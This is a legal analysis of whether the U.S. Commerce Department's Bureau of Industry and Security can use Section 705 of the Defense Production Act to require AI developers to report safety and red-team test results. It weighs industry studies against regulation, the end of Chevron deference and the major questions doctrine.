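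The government uses an industry study to learn what an industry can supply for defense. It uses a regulatory report to learn how a company is behaving, so that it can make the company behave differently. If the Army asks every tire maker how many truck tires it can produce in a month and how long they last, it is studying the industry. A road-safety agency that makes the same companies report every burst tire so that it can order recalls is regulating them. Both might ask for the failure rate of the same tire, so a single question rarely shows whether a report is a study or a form of regulation, and how the reporting is set up is better evidence.

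| Mark | Industry study | Regulatory report |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once, or when the agency needs new data | A standing duty that lasts as long as the activity |
| Who must answer | Companies the agency selects and writes to | Any company whose activity fits the rule |
| Level of detail | Findings about the industry as a whole | Findings about a particular company |
| Subject | Capacity, including what the products can do | Conduct, such as the precautions a company takes |
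| Use of the answers | Buying, financing and planning | Orders, penalties and permits |

The DPA does not define "industry studies", so a court would have to weigh features like these against each other. It would also have to distinguish between "regulation" as a binding rule and "regulation" as control over what companies do. Section 705 lets the President demand information "by regulation", so BIS did not exceed its power merely by proposing a binding rule. The critics meant control over what companies do. The fullest legal defense of the proposal is *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), by Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock called the rule a regulation in the title but still concluded that it was lawful.

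### The proposed rule against these marks

The quarterly schedule was the easiest part of the reporting requirement to criticize. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, objected in October 2024 that developers would face "ongoing and indefinite" reporting. Bullock concedes that earlier surveys, including one of the artificial intelligence industry in 1994, were one-offs that each led to a long written assessment. But he points out that nothing in the DPA prohibits continuous surveys. Section 705 supports his reading, since it also lets officials require companies to keep records, which is naturally a continuing duty. Repeating a survey also does not make it supervision. Federal statisticians, for example, ask employers about their payrolls every month without controlling whom they hire.

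A better objection is that a study should produce findings. BIS did not describe any report that would come from the quarterly answers, so a company could fairly have asked what BIS was studying and when it would finish. BIS could have met this objection by committing to a yearly assessment, even an unpublished one.

The rule also looked like regulation in how it identified companies. BIS picks the recipients of an ordinary survey, but the rule would have relied on developers to monitor their own plans and come forward. Regulators often work this way, imposing a duty on anyone who engages in a certain activity. BIS had a practical reason to do the same, since it could hardly know which companies were planning a training run. The rule would also have required developers only to give notice, which is a much milder duty than getting approval.

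The level of detail is weaker evidence of regulation, because every BIS survey collects company data. BIS said in the Federal Register that it wanted to determine "which models are secure enough" to go into products essential to national defense. That would mean judging individual models, but any careful buyer does that too, and an industry with so few suppliers is hard to study without looking at each supplier.

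The rule's subject matter was mixed. How many companies have the hardware to train a large model is a question about capacity. Test results are closer to the life of the Army's tires because they describe the product. BIS argued that officials would struggle to use an unreliable model where "the margin for error is small". This is the best reply to the claim that safety has nothing to do with supply, since an industry has supplied little if its models fail on unusual inputs.

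The reply is weaker for another of the rule's topics, the measures a company had taken "to meet safety objectives". BIS did not say whose objectives it meant. An answer about the company's own objectives would help a buyer learn whether the developer had fixed a weakness, but an answer about the government's objectives would be a compliance report. A question about whether the board of directors had reviewed the tests would have even less to do with capacity, because it concerns how the company runs itself.

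### What officials could do with the answers

The government's strongest argument that regular reporting is an industry study concerns how it would use the answers, and this should also be the most important factor. Regulation matters to a company because officials can make it change what it does. The proposed rule set no safety standard and gave BIS no power to delay a model or punish a bad result, so a developer whose model failed every test could have complied by reporting the failures.

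Several critics described a more coercive scheme than the one BIS proposed. NTU called the 2023 order a "backdoor licensing regime", but licensing officials can refuse a license, and BIS would have had no equivalent power. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute similarly told a House hearing on March 21, 2024 that developers of high-risk AI would have to submit to "government-run red teaming" and seek permission to innovate (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024, hearing transcript), but the order's reporting section provided for neither.

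*Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson 2024), written testimony for the same hearing, states this objection more accurately. Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that the order would push companies to adopt the government's quality controls for products sold to ordinary customers. Under the order, developers were to report results from tests based on NIST guidance, and a company that must report its score on an official test has a reason to build its product around that test. BIS weakened the objection when it left the NIST guidance out of its proposed rule.

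Chilson also told the subcommittee that a developer might keep its models below the computing threshold to avoid reporting. If so, a duty to report could affect conduct without restricting it. But any duty that starts at a certain size has this effect, and it seems unlikely that a company would give up a more capable model to avoid a few hundred hours of paperwork. A more serious worry is that it might do so to protect its secrets.

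The risk of informal pressure is harder to dismiss. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned at the hearing of "jawboning", in which officials lean on a company without issuing an order. Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, asked whether developers should have to hand over test results about politics or religion. An official who knows a model's worst results can use them to pressure its developer. But any sensitive information the government holds carries that risk, so it is more a reason to restrict how the answers are used than to call the survey unlawful.

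OpenAI asked for such a restriction. According to Bullock, OpenAI's comment on the rule urged BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it only to "verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This wording would have given OpenAI little protection, because it largely repeats the stated purpose of the order's reporting section, and verifying that a company's AI is safe comes close to supervising the company.

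Mehra argues that the reports seemed designed more to inform future regulation than to support defense production. Some of the rule's supporters described it in ways that support her argument. Bullock called the rule "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models", and wrote that it would give BIS the experience it would need for more ambitious schemes. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* said the reports would help BIS learn whether innovation was meeting military needs and whether developers were testing models for safety before releasing them to the public. Only the question about military needs clearly belongs in an industrial base study.

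Even so, a study does not become unlawful because a later regulator might find it useful. BIS's survey of chip companies, for example, could help Congress write a law on chips. But a question would be a problem if only a future regulator needed the answer, because it would not serve the study that justified the demand.

### Whether a demand must serve Title I or Title III

Chilson's written testimony also contains the most specific argument about the purpose limit. He noted that the order cited the DPA without naming a section, and identified Section 705 as the likeliest basis. The government most commonly uses that section, he wrote, for assessments that show where to expand production under Title III, whereas the order's reporting duties would not expand production at all. Spelled out, the argument runs:

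1. A demand under Section 705 must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the DPA.
2. Administering the DPA means using its powers to direct or finance production, mainly under Titles I and III.
3. Reports on AI safety do not help officials use those powers.
4. Section 705 therefore does not authorize the reports.

The opening premise comes from the statute, and Mehra relies on it too. The argument is weak where it claims that administering the act means using Titles I and III. In 2003, Congress confirmed the power to conduct industry studies without requiring that a loan or a rated order follow. Officials are also not limited to what they "most commonly" do with a survey. For example, they plan to use answers to the 2026 survey of 3D printing partly to set common qualification standards for military parts. Chilson could still reply that the 2003 sentence describes part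 of the power to administer the act, so a study must serve the act in some way. That is probably right, but it does little to help his argument, because assessing the industrial base is itself part of the act's declared policy. The better reading is that a study by itself counts as administering the act, provided that it actually assesses what the industry can do for national defense.

Chilson put the premise about usefulness more sharply in his oral testimony. He said the United States already led the world in AI, so there was no threat to supply, and the order would produce nothing except sensitive documents. But all industry surveys produce only information, including BIS's study of space suppliers. Officials could use the test results, for example, to decide which model was fit for a weapons program before they placed a rated order.

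His argument is stronger against one of BIS's stated reasons, that the information would show whether "action is needed" to ensure that the defense industrial base makes the safest and most reliable products in the world. The DPA gives the government no general power to order a developer to make a commercial model safer. If the answers could be used only to support such an order, officials would be collecting information to exercise a power they do not have.

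Mace asked the witnesses whether the same reasoning would let officials demand secret plans from any emerging technology company. Chilson said that the order offered "no limiting principle". The statute does set a loose limit, because officials must be able to explain how the information they demand would improve their understanding of what the industry can supply for defense.

### The claims that the act covers only production and emergencies

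On February 2, 2024, twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to a press release from the Utah Attorney General, they argued that the DPA lets the President order the production of materials for military defense, but not supervise the development of a new technology. Mace cited the letter at the hearing and called the use of the act "quite frankly, illegal". Thierer said the order had flipped the act "on its head", turning a law meant to encourage production into one that would curb innovation.

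After the 2003 amendment, the DPA cannot be read to cover only orders to produce things, because that reading would rule out every industry survey. The attorneys general have a stronger argument when they object to supervision, but they assumed that the order required companies to run tests, which its text does not expressly do.

At the hearing, Representative Tim Burchett also asked whether the government had used the DPA to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Thierer and Chilson both said they knew of no earlier example. They were mistaken, because BIS had been sending out compulsory surveys for nearly four decades, and Chilson's own written testimony mentioned them. Chilson later made the narrower claim that nobody had used the act for "a regulatory purpose" like this one. That claim is defensible, but he was assuming that the purpose was regulatory,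 which is the point in dispute.

Other critics argued that the act applies only in an emergency. Chilson wrote that rapid progress in AI was not an emergency, and Mace said that the country was not at war and that the new powers had "no logical sunset". In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo that the DPA was a wartime law for securing munitions, and that the AI developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), published by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the rule, quotes her reply that modern defense depends on AI, chips and drones as well as "tanks and missiles". Her reply did not explain why the act would allow permanent reporting.

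The emergency argument fails because the text of Section 705 does not require an emergency. Mehra, who agrees with these critics on much else, quotes the act's reference to defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Bullock recounts that President George H. W. Bush raised a similar doubt in 1992. After signing a renewal of the act, Bush said that collecting industrial data under Section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on the people who own and work in American businesses. Congress nevertheless confirmed the power to conduct studies eleven years later, without confining it to wartime.

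In *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, a letter to a House subcommittee, Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024) complained on behalf of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation that the act lacks checks and balances. That may be a good reason to amend the act, but it fits poorly with the foundation's claim that BIS lacked clear authority, because a statute with too few limits is more likely to permit the reports than to forbid them.

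### Objections that Congress had not decided

In a letter to Raimondo on July 1, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the order's reporting duties "expansive, invasive, and novel requirements that Congress never expressly enacted into law". He mostly asked who was staffing the department's AI work, and he did not mention the DPA. Cruz was correct that no statute refers to AI safety reports. Whether Congress had to mention them depends on how courts treat general words in a statute, which is a separate question from whether the reports are a study.

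Some other objections in Congress were about policy and do not affect the meaning of Section 705. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers called Biden's use of the DPA inconsistent because he had invoked it for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production. An inconsistent use of a power can still be lawful. Mace's fear that the collected data would give foreign hackers a list of targets is a reason to protect the data.

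Democrats at the March hearing defended the order mostly by blaming Congress. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that when one branch fails to act, the others must fill the vacuum. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution likewise said that Biden had invoked the DPA "in absence of congressional action". This is a weak legal argument, since the President gains no statutory power when Congress fails to pass a bill. Chilson's opposite argument, that the President could not act because Congress was considering AI bills, is also weak, because a pending bill does not take away a power that an existing statute grants.

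### What industry asked for

The companies and trade associations that commented on the proposed rule in October 2024 were less hostile to it than the politicians and think tanks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) did not object to BIS's legal authority. It wanted annual reports instead of quarterly ones. It also said that BIS's estimate of 333 hours per company was too low, because a developer would need to involve its red team, computing staff, sales forecasters and lawyers. Finally, it asked BIS to keep the reports secure and exempt them from public records requests.

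CCIA, a technology trade association, asked for reports once or twice a year in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), and said it appreciated BIS's efforts to make sure the models operate safely and reliably. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, supported the order's broad aims but warned that quarterly reports would be a significant burden. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, and better protection for the data. He found that none of the leading developers that commented had objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

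NetChoice, another technology trade association, was much harsher in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. Its vice president, Carl Szabo, called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy". He was attacking the whole order, which directed dozens of agencies to act on AI, so his phrase is weak evidence of whether the reports to BIS were a study.

The mild comments suggest that the companies with the most at stake saw the rule as a burden they could negotiate over rather than a takeover of their business. But developers did not concede the legal question by commenting mildly. They had already promised to share some safety information voluntarily, and they had little to gain from a public fight with a department that also controls their exports.

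Some supporters wanted a stronger rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* proposed expanding the quarterly reports to give a truer picture of red-team results, and adding a confidential channel for employees of AI companies. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, also recommended letting individual staff and outside parties report voluntarily. These changes might have produced more honest information, but they would also have made the program look more like supervision, because an agency that invites employees to report on their employer is usually checking up on the company.

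The Center for AI Policy proposed that BIS meet regularly with the Defense Department's AI office to learn which innovations mattered to the military. These meetings would also have helped BIS legally. BIS's surveys usually begin with a request from an agency that needs the answers, but the AI reports began with a presidential order about AI safety. If defense buyers had helped choose the questions, BIS could much more easily have shown that it was studying what the industry could supply.

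### Critics who wanted a new statute

Many who disputed BIS's authority accepted at least some of its goal. The attorneys general said they shared the aim of "safe, trustworthy AI" and urged the administration to work with Congress. Thierer asked Congress for a flexible, risk-based framework that would also override conflicting state laws. Bullock, on the other side of the dispute, wrote that in an ideal world Congress would explicitly authorize a reporting system.

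Mehra was more skeptical. She noted that members of Congress had introduced more than 120 bills on AI and passed only a handful, mostly to promote research. She expected that any new law would give broad powers to agencies that depend on the largest developers for expertise. She preferred a narrower order under the DPA, aimed at specific foreign threats.

Her approach would be quicker, and would probably satisfy the purpose limit if officials asked only about defense needs. It would not suit a government that wanted to check the safety of every powerful model before the public could use it. Congress would have to authorize that kind of supervision openly and decide what officials may do when a company reports a bad result, which Section 705 does not address.

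## How courts would read the statute after the end of Chevron deference

Senator Cruz complained that Congress had never expressly enacted the AI reporting duties. That is a serious legal objection only if the duties required express authorization from Congress. Section 705 lets the President require "reports" without specifying their subject, and since Chevron deference ended in June 2024, judges have had more freedom to decide for themselves how broadly to read such general wording.

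### What Loper Bright changed

For forty years, federal judges followed a rule called Chevron deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case about air pollution. When a company challenged an agency's reading of a statute, the judge first asked whether Congress had settled the point. If the statute was ambiguous, the judge had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if another reading was better.

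The U.S. Supreme Court ended Chevron deference on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Court held that Chevron deference violated Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). Judges must now find the single "best" reading of a statute, as described in *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a paper from the environmental law group CAELP.

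Section 705 does not define "capabilities." A judge who thinks the word covers only an industry's output would now rule for the developer. Under Chevron, the same judge would have had to accept BIS's view that it includes product safety, if that view was reasonable.

The end of Chevron deference may have hurt BIS less than it seems. Many agencies share responsibility for the DPA, and even under Chevron, courts were often reluctant to defer to one agency's reading of a statute that several administer. BIS also published its proposed rule about eleven weeks after the Supreme Court overruled Chevron, so it knew that it could not count on deference.

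Judges may still seek help from an agency's interpretation of a statute, according to the opinion in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*. They tend to give that interpretation more weight if the agency has been consistent. Consistency helps BIS defend its general power to send surveys, which the Commerce Department has claimed since the mid-1980s. It helps much less with quarterly AI reports, because in 2015 BIS described its surveys as "one-time exercises".

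Courts must also give significant deference to an agency's findings of fact, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024). If BIS found that makers of missile software were about to adopt a frontier model, a judge would probably accept the finding. The judge would then decide independently whether that fact made the model's test results a proper subject for an industry study.

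### Two readings of "in his discretion"

Congress can still hand a decision to the executive branch. If the best reading of a statute is that Congress did so, the judge identifies the limits of that power and checks that officials reasoned properly within them. *Loper Bright* gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency some flexibility. Section 705 uses that word and goes further by expressly mentioning discretion. It covers whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the act.

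The government would argue that these words leave the judgment almost entirely to the President because Congress could not predict what officials would need to know about industries that did not yet exist. On this reading, a judge would ask only whether the President could reasonably think that red-team results would help him administer the act. BIS's explanation that officials need to know which models are secure enough for defense products would probably meet that test.

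A developer would argue that the President has discretion over what information he needs for a lawful purpose, but not over which purposes are lawful. Mehra reads Section 705 this way. A judge would then interpret "administration", "industry studies" and "national defense" as ordinary legal terms. The developer could add that "in his discretion" appears in the section's opening sentence but not in the 2003 sentence on industry studies. The government could fairly answer that the 2003 sentence describes part of the same authority and so carries the same discretion.

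The developer has the better argument about purpose. If the President could decide for himself what counts as administering the act, the purpose limit would not constrain him. The statute in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* similarly let the President act as he "shall deem necessary", and the appeals court still held him to the statute's purposes.

But winning this argument may not help the developer much. Once a judge accepts that BIS is genuinely studying whether AI models are fit for defense work, the President's discretion probably covers which test results to request and in how much detail. A developer would therefore do better to contest whether the study is real than to argue that BIS could have managed with fewer documents, which is unlikely to persuade a judge.

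### What makes a question "major"

The major questions doctrine adds a test when the executive branch claims an unusual power. Chief Justice Roberts summarized the doctrine's leading cases in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court decision that struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

The statute in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) let the Environmental Protection Agency determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The agency claimed this let it push the whole country away from coal. Closing coal plants reduces emissions, so the words could have had that meaning. The Court rejected the claim because it doubted that Congress would leave so large a decision to an agency in such general terms.

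*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a statute that let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" student-aid rules during a national emergency. The Biden administration tried to use it to cancel $430 billion in student debt. Again, the Court did not believe that Congress had granted so much power with those words. In both cases the government needed "clear congressional authorization" and did not have it.

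The doctrine changes the outcome only when the government would otherwise win. If the ordinary meaning of the statute does not cover what officials did, the government loses without it. When judges do apply the doctrine, they have no fixed checklist, but they usually look at:

- how much economic and political weight the claimed power carries;
- whether officials have claimed it before;
- whether they are using an old statute to deal with a new problem;
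- whether Congress has been debating the matter and declining to act;
- whether the subject is within the agency's expertise;
- whether the statutory language is vague or obscure.

### How AI reporting compares

The economic weight of AI reporting is tiny beside that of the major cases:

| Action | Words the government relied on | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on evictions during COVID-19 | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Nearly $50 billion |
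| Workplace vaccine mandate | "safe and healthful working conditions" | 84 million people |
| Nationwide shift away from coal | "best system of emission reduction" | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| Student debt cancellation | "waive or modify" | $430 billion |
| Emergency tariffs | "regulate … importation" | A projected $4 trillion reduction in the deficit |
| BIS's proposed AI reports | "require such reports" | 5,000 hours of work a year |

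At $500 an hour, 5,000 hours of work would cost $2.5 million. The Chamber of Commerce thought BIS's estimate too low, but even if the cost were 100 times as high, it would be $250 million, or 1/200 of the figure in the eviction case. BIS also expected no more than 15 companies to report. Mehra argues that compliance could delay new AI products, which would cost developers much more than the paperwork. That might happen if a company chose to wait for officials' reactions, but the proposed rule did not require it to wait.

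A developer would do better to emphasize how broad the claimed power is. In the tariff case, Roberts stressed that the President was claiming a power to set tariffs of any size, on any country, for any length of time. Justice Gorsuch noted that another President could use the same power to put tariffs on gas-powered cars because of climate change. A developer could similarly ask whether Section 705 would let a President demand every carmaker's crash tests and every drug company's trial results. The question is fair, but the comparison with tariffs is limited because a President could not use Section 705 to recall cars, even after obtaining the crash tests.

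Whether the power is new depends on how one describes it. Compulsory industry surveys are decades old, and BIS surveyed the AI industry in 1994, but a permanent duty to report safety tests has no precedent under the act. The 2011 telecommunications survey is the closest, but one example may not be enough. In the tariff case, the government relied on a 10 percent tariff that President Nixon imposed in 1971, which a lower court had upheld under an earlier statute with the same wording. The Supreme Court replied that one limited decision did not give the words a "well-settled" meaning.

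Congress confirmed the survey power in 2003, but it has never confirmed a power to impose tariffs through the emergency statute. The government therefore has a stronger history to rely on here, though that history supports a survey more than it supports a permanent reporting program.

The statute's age matters mainly if officials use it on a problem Congress did not have in mind. The DPA dates from 1950 and its sentence on industry studies from 2003, but industry studies are meant to answer questions like whether defense suppliers can rely on a new technology. Whether a consumer chatbot is safe for the public is a different question, and a judge would be right to ask why BIS was using a defense statute to address it.

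Mehra points out that state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 80, which she treats as a sign that Congress has yet to address the issue. The numbers show that AI is politically important, but they show little about what Congress authorized in 2003. The Supreme Court has been most skeptical when Congress "conspicuously and repeatedly declined" to authorize the action an agency took. To use that argument, a developer would need to show that Congress had considered requiring safety reports and refused.

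Courts would also consider BIS's expertise. The Court was suspicious when a public health agency tried to regulate evictions and when a workplace safety agency tried to get much of the public vaccinated. Studying the suppliers of military software would be usual work for BIS. Its legal position would be weaker if it judged whether models were safe for everyone, although it could ask NIST for help.

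The wording of Section 705 helps both sides. Judges are reluctant to find a large power hidden in a minor provision, but this section is the act's main source of power to obtain information, and it expressly mentions reports. That helps the government. Developers can argue that "information" is a very general word. Gorsuch warned against finding extraordinary powers in general language and cited *Entick v. Carrington*, a 1765 English case in which a minister had ordered the seizure of an author's papers. The judge, Lord Camden, said that such a power "ought to be as clear as it is extensive". A developer withholding red-team results would surely quote that line. But the minister had no clear legal authority to take the papers, whereas Congress has authorized the President to inspect company records.

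The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed even large programs to rest on general statutory language. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), it allowed a vaccine requirement for millions of health workers under a general power to set safety rules for health facilities. The statute did not mention vaccines, but the government had regularly required health workers to take safety precautions. BIS could make a similar argument for a survey that resembled its earlier ones.

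Given these signs, a court is unlikely to treat a small survey as a major question. The outcome for a permanent program is less certain, mostly because it is new and its logic could extend to other industries, but its low cost would still be a good reason not to apply the doctrine.

### How the justices divided over tariffs

The tariff case arose under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property to deal with an unusual foreign threat. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on imports from all trading partners. By February 20, 2026, the government had collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). That day, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA did not authorize the tariffs.

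In the Supreme Court's tariffs case, all six justices in the majority agreed that the ordinary meaning of the statute at issue did not include tariffs. But they "fractured sharply" over the major questions doctrine, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson considered it unnecessary, and Jackson also relied on congressional committee reports. Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito.

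Even the justices who accept the doctrine disagree about what it is. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counted four opinions that embraced it in different ways. Gorsuch treats it as a firm rule that protects Congress's power to make law, so the President must always show clear authority for an extraordinary power. Barrett sees it as part of reading words in context. Her best-known example is a babysitter who is given a credit card and told to make sure the children have fun. That instruction would presumably let the sitter buy them ice cream, but the sitter would need more to take them to an amusement park for two days. Barrett would accept less explicit evidence than Gorsuch would that Congress meant to grant a large power.

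Kagan's method would help the government more in an AI case. She noted that IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction combine to authorize 99 actions. None of the other 98 raises revenue, so she reasoned that tariffs did not belong on the list. A demand for test results fits easily among the powers listed in Section 705, but an order to delay a model's release would be as unlike those powers as tariffs were unlike the others in IEEPA.

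Another of the majority's arguments could help a developer. Roberts wrote that if "regulate" were as broad as the dissent believed, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". Similarly, if the President could use Section 705 to collect anything of interest to national defense, Congress would hardly have needed to specify that industry studies must assess the capabilities of the industrial base.

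Kavanaugh argued that tariffs were a traditional way to regulate imports, and that it made little sense for Congress to let a President ban all Chinese goods but not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. He thought IEEPA authorized tariffs clearly enough to satisfy even the major questions doctrine. His approach would also favor the government on AI reports, since he gives weight to familiar practice and does not require Congress to name each specific power.

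A developer would struggle to find five votes for applying the major questions doctrine on the Court as it stood in February 2026. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett might apply it if they thought the reporting program important enough, but the developer would still need two more justices. Kagan and Sotomayor dissented in the earlier cases on evictions, vaccines, coal and student debt, and would probably read a broad grant of power broadly. The three dissenters in the tariff case do not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, and might extend that view to a defense statute. The Regulatory Review says the doctrine appears "more tenuous" after the tariff decision. A developer should therefore try to win on the ordinary meaning of Section 705, since the tariff challengers won all six justices in the majority on ordinary meaning.

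### Emergency and national security statutes

The government argued in the tariff case that the major questions doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts rejected this, quoting an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, but it is still a warning to officials who might rely on the DPA's wartime origins. Section 705 does not require an emergency, so the government would gain little by claiming one.

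A national security exception to the major questions doctrine would help the government. Justice Kavanaugh proposed one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a dispute about subsidies for telephone and internet service. He reasoned that the doctrine reflects what Congress normally intends, and that Congress normally intends to give the President flexibility in national security and foreign policy. He wrote only for himself, and his opinion does not bind lower courts, but Justices Thomas and Alito joined him when he repeated the argument in *Learning Resources*.

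Roberts accepted that Congress may give the President broad authority in many security matters, but he objected to extending the exception to tariffs because only Congress can impose them in peacetime. Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs (the three dissenters, plus Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who do not use it at all) and concluded that the question was at least open. His count is fair, but the last three also showed that they can rule against a President without the doctrine.

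It is also uncertain whether AI reporting would qualify for such an exception. The DPA concerns national defense, but Section 4.2 mostly required American companies to report on products they were developing at home. Kavanaugh noted that the tariffs did not apply to goods produced in America. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the best historical warning for the government, the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize private steel mills during the Korean War. No statute authorized the seizure, so the case does not decide what Section 705 permits. It does show that a President needs legal authority over domestic industry even when acting for defense in wartime.

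Gorsuch suggested a narrower exception, in which the doctrine may have less force when a statute overlaps with a power that the Constitution gives the President directly, such as command of the armed forces. A demand for a model's reliability tests would be closely connected to that command if soldiers were already using the model to choose targets, but not if the company sold it only to the public. This distinction is probably more useful than asking whether a whole statute concerns national security.

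Apart from *Chevron*, courts have traditionally deferred to Presidents on national security. Mehra cites *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Court upheld restrictions on entry by people from certain countries and said that national security called for especially deferential review. But that case concerned the entry of foreigners, over which the President has broad statutory and constitutional authority. Courts also have more reason to defer to predictions about danger than to an interpretation of a statute. A judge could accept that terrorists might misuse a model and still conclude that Congress had not authorized officials to collect its test results.

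The government could instead cite *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorized "necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The principal opinion concluded that this included detaining captured enemy fighters, because detention is a normal part of war. The government could argue that collecting test results is likewise a normal part of studying a defense industry. This argument works reasonably well for tests of whether an enemy could manipulate a military model, but an indefinite reporting program is harder to describe as a normal part of a study.

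### Presidential orders and the act's economic powers

The government might also argue that the doctrine restrains agencies but not the President, whom voters elect. Appeals courts divided on this after President Biden required federal contractors to vaccinate their workers. In *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), the Fifth Circuit applied the doctrine to the President's order. In *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that it did not apply to presidential action, but later vacated that ruling because the dispute had become moot.

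The tariff case makes an exemption for Presidents harder to defend. Roberts applied the doctrine to tariffs that the President had imposed in his own name, and Kavanaugh based his proposed exception on foreign affairs, not on the President's office. In January 2025, Mehra wrote only that it was "not inconceivable" that courts would apply the doctrine to executive orders. An exemption for Presidents would matter little to BIS's proposed rule, since an agency would have issued and enforced it.

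A better argument for the government is that the DPA openly gives the President economic power. Rozenshtein calls it "an explicit economic-direction statute" and says that Congress clearly authorized some kinds of compulsion. He was discussing Title I, though, and warned that the doctrine would be a greater obstacle the further the government went beyond asking for priority access to existing products. Requiring reports is much less intrusive than taking over a company's production schedule, so a court should be less surprised to find that Congress allowed it.

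The government should not argue that the power to direct production automatically includes the smaller power to demand reports. The majority rejected similar reasoning in *Learning Resources*. IEEPA lets a President ban imports, but the Court held that tariffs differ from a ban in kind, not just in severity. The government does not need this argument for AI reports, because Section 705 already mentions reports. It will have more difficulty showing that the reports serve a purpose the section allows.

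### A single survey or a permanent duty

Suppose BIS sends a dozen developers a one-time demand for the results of tests they have already run on whether their models can attack computer networks. BIS says it will use the results to advise the Pentagon on which kinds of model are secure enough for military software, and that it plans to finish the study within a year. Suppose instead that BIS issues a regulation requiring every developer of a large model to report all its safety tests every quarter, with no end date. Neither demand requires developers to run new tests, a requirement that would raise a separate legal problem.

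The single survey is much safer. It matches the 2003 sentence on industry studies almost word for word, resembles what BIS has done for decades, and covers a subject closely connected to national defense. A developer could object that the answers would be dangerous if they leaked, but that objection mainly concerns whether the demand is "appropriate", where the President's discretion is strongest. A judge would have little reason to consider the major questions doctrine.

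The permanent duty has some support in the text, but it would cover tests unrelated to defense and might not be tied to any identifiable study. Both are problems under an ordinary reading of Section 705 and would probably trouble a judge more than the cost of the reports. The duty would also look more like the AI oversight that Congress has been debating, which would give a developer its best chance to invoke the doctrine.

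BIS could improve the regulation by limiting it to tests relevant to defense, committing to a yearly assessment and setting an end date. That version would have a reasonable chance in court, though it would still be riskier than a survey. Alternatively, BIS could send a new survey each year with its own stated purpose. If the questions never changed, a judge might see the surveys as, in effect, a permanent duty. But BIS would have to justify each survey separately, and losing a case over one would not necessarily end the others.

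## Whether the government can require new tests or only existing results

Even a narrow survey on a clear defense topic will not produce results from a test the developer never ran. Section 705 does not mention testing, so the government would have to base an order to run a test on the section's language about information, reports, records or inspections.

### Five demands of increasing weight

Suppose BIS wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. It could tell the developer to:

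1. hand over an existing report;
2. answer questions from what its staff already know;
3. compile or calculate new figures from data it already has;
4. keep specified records of any tests it runs in the future;
5. run a specified test and report the result.

A finished red-team report is "information" on any reading of the word, and it is also one of the "records" that officials may inspect. The company does not have to create anything, so its objections will be about secrecy or relevance.

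"Information" also covers facts that nobody has written down. For example, the head of the red team may remember that the model correctly diagnosed a failed experiment, which the report left out. Officials can ask about it in writing or under oath. If the staff do not know the answer, they can say so, and the duty to provide information does not require them to find out.

The government would rely on the word "reports" to require new figures. Suppose a developer saved 2,000 answers from tests of three versions of its model, and BIS asks what share of each version's answers a novice could have used. If the developer has already graded the answers, an employee only has to count them. BIS surveys routinely require this sort of work, but BIS has usually asked only for what companies already know, as in the 2024 chip survey.

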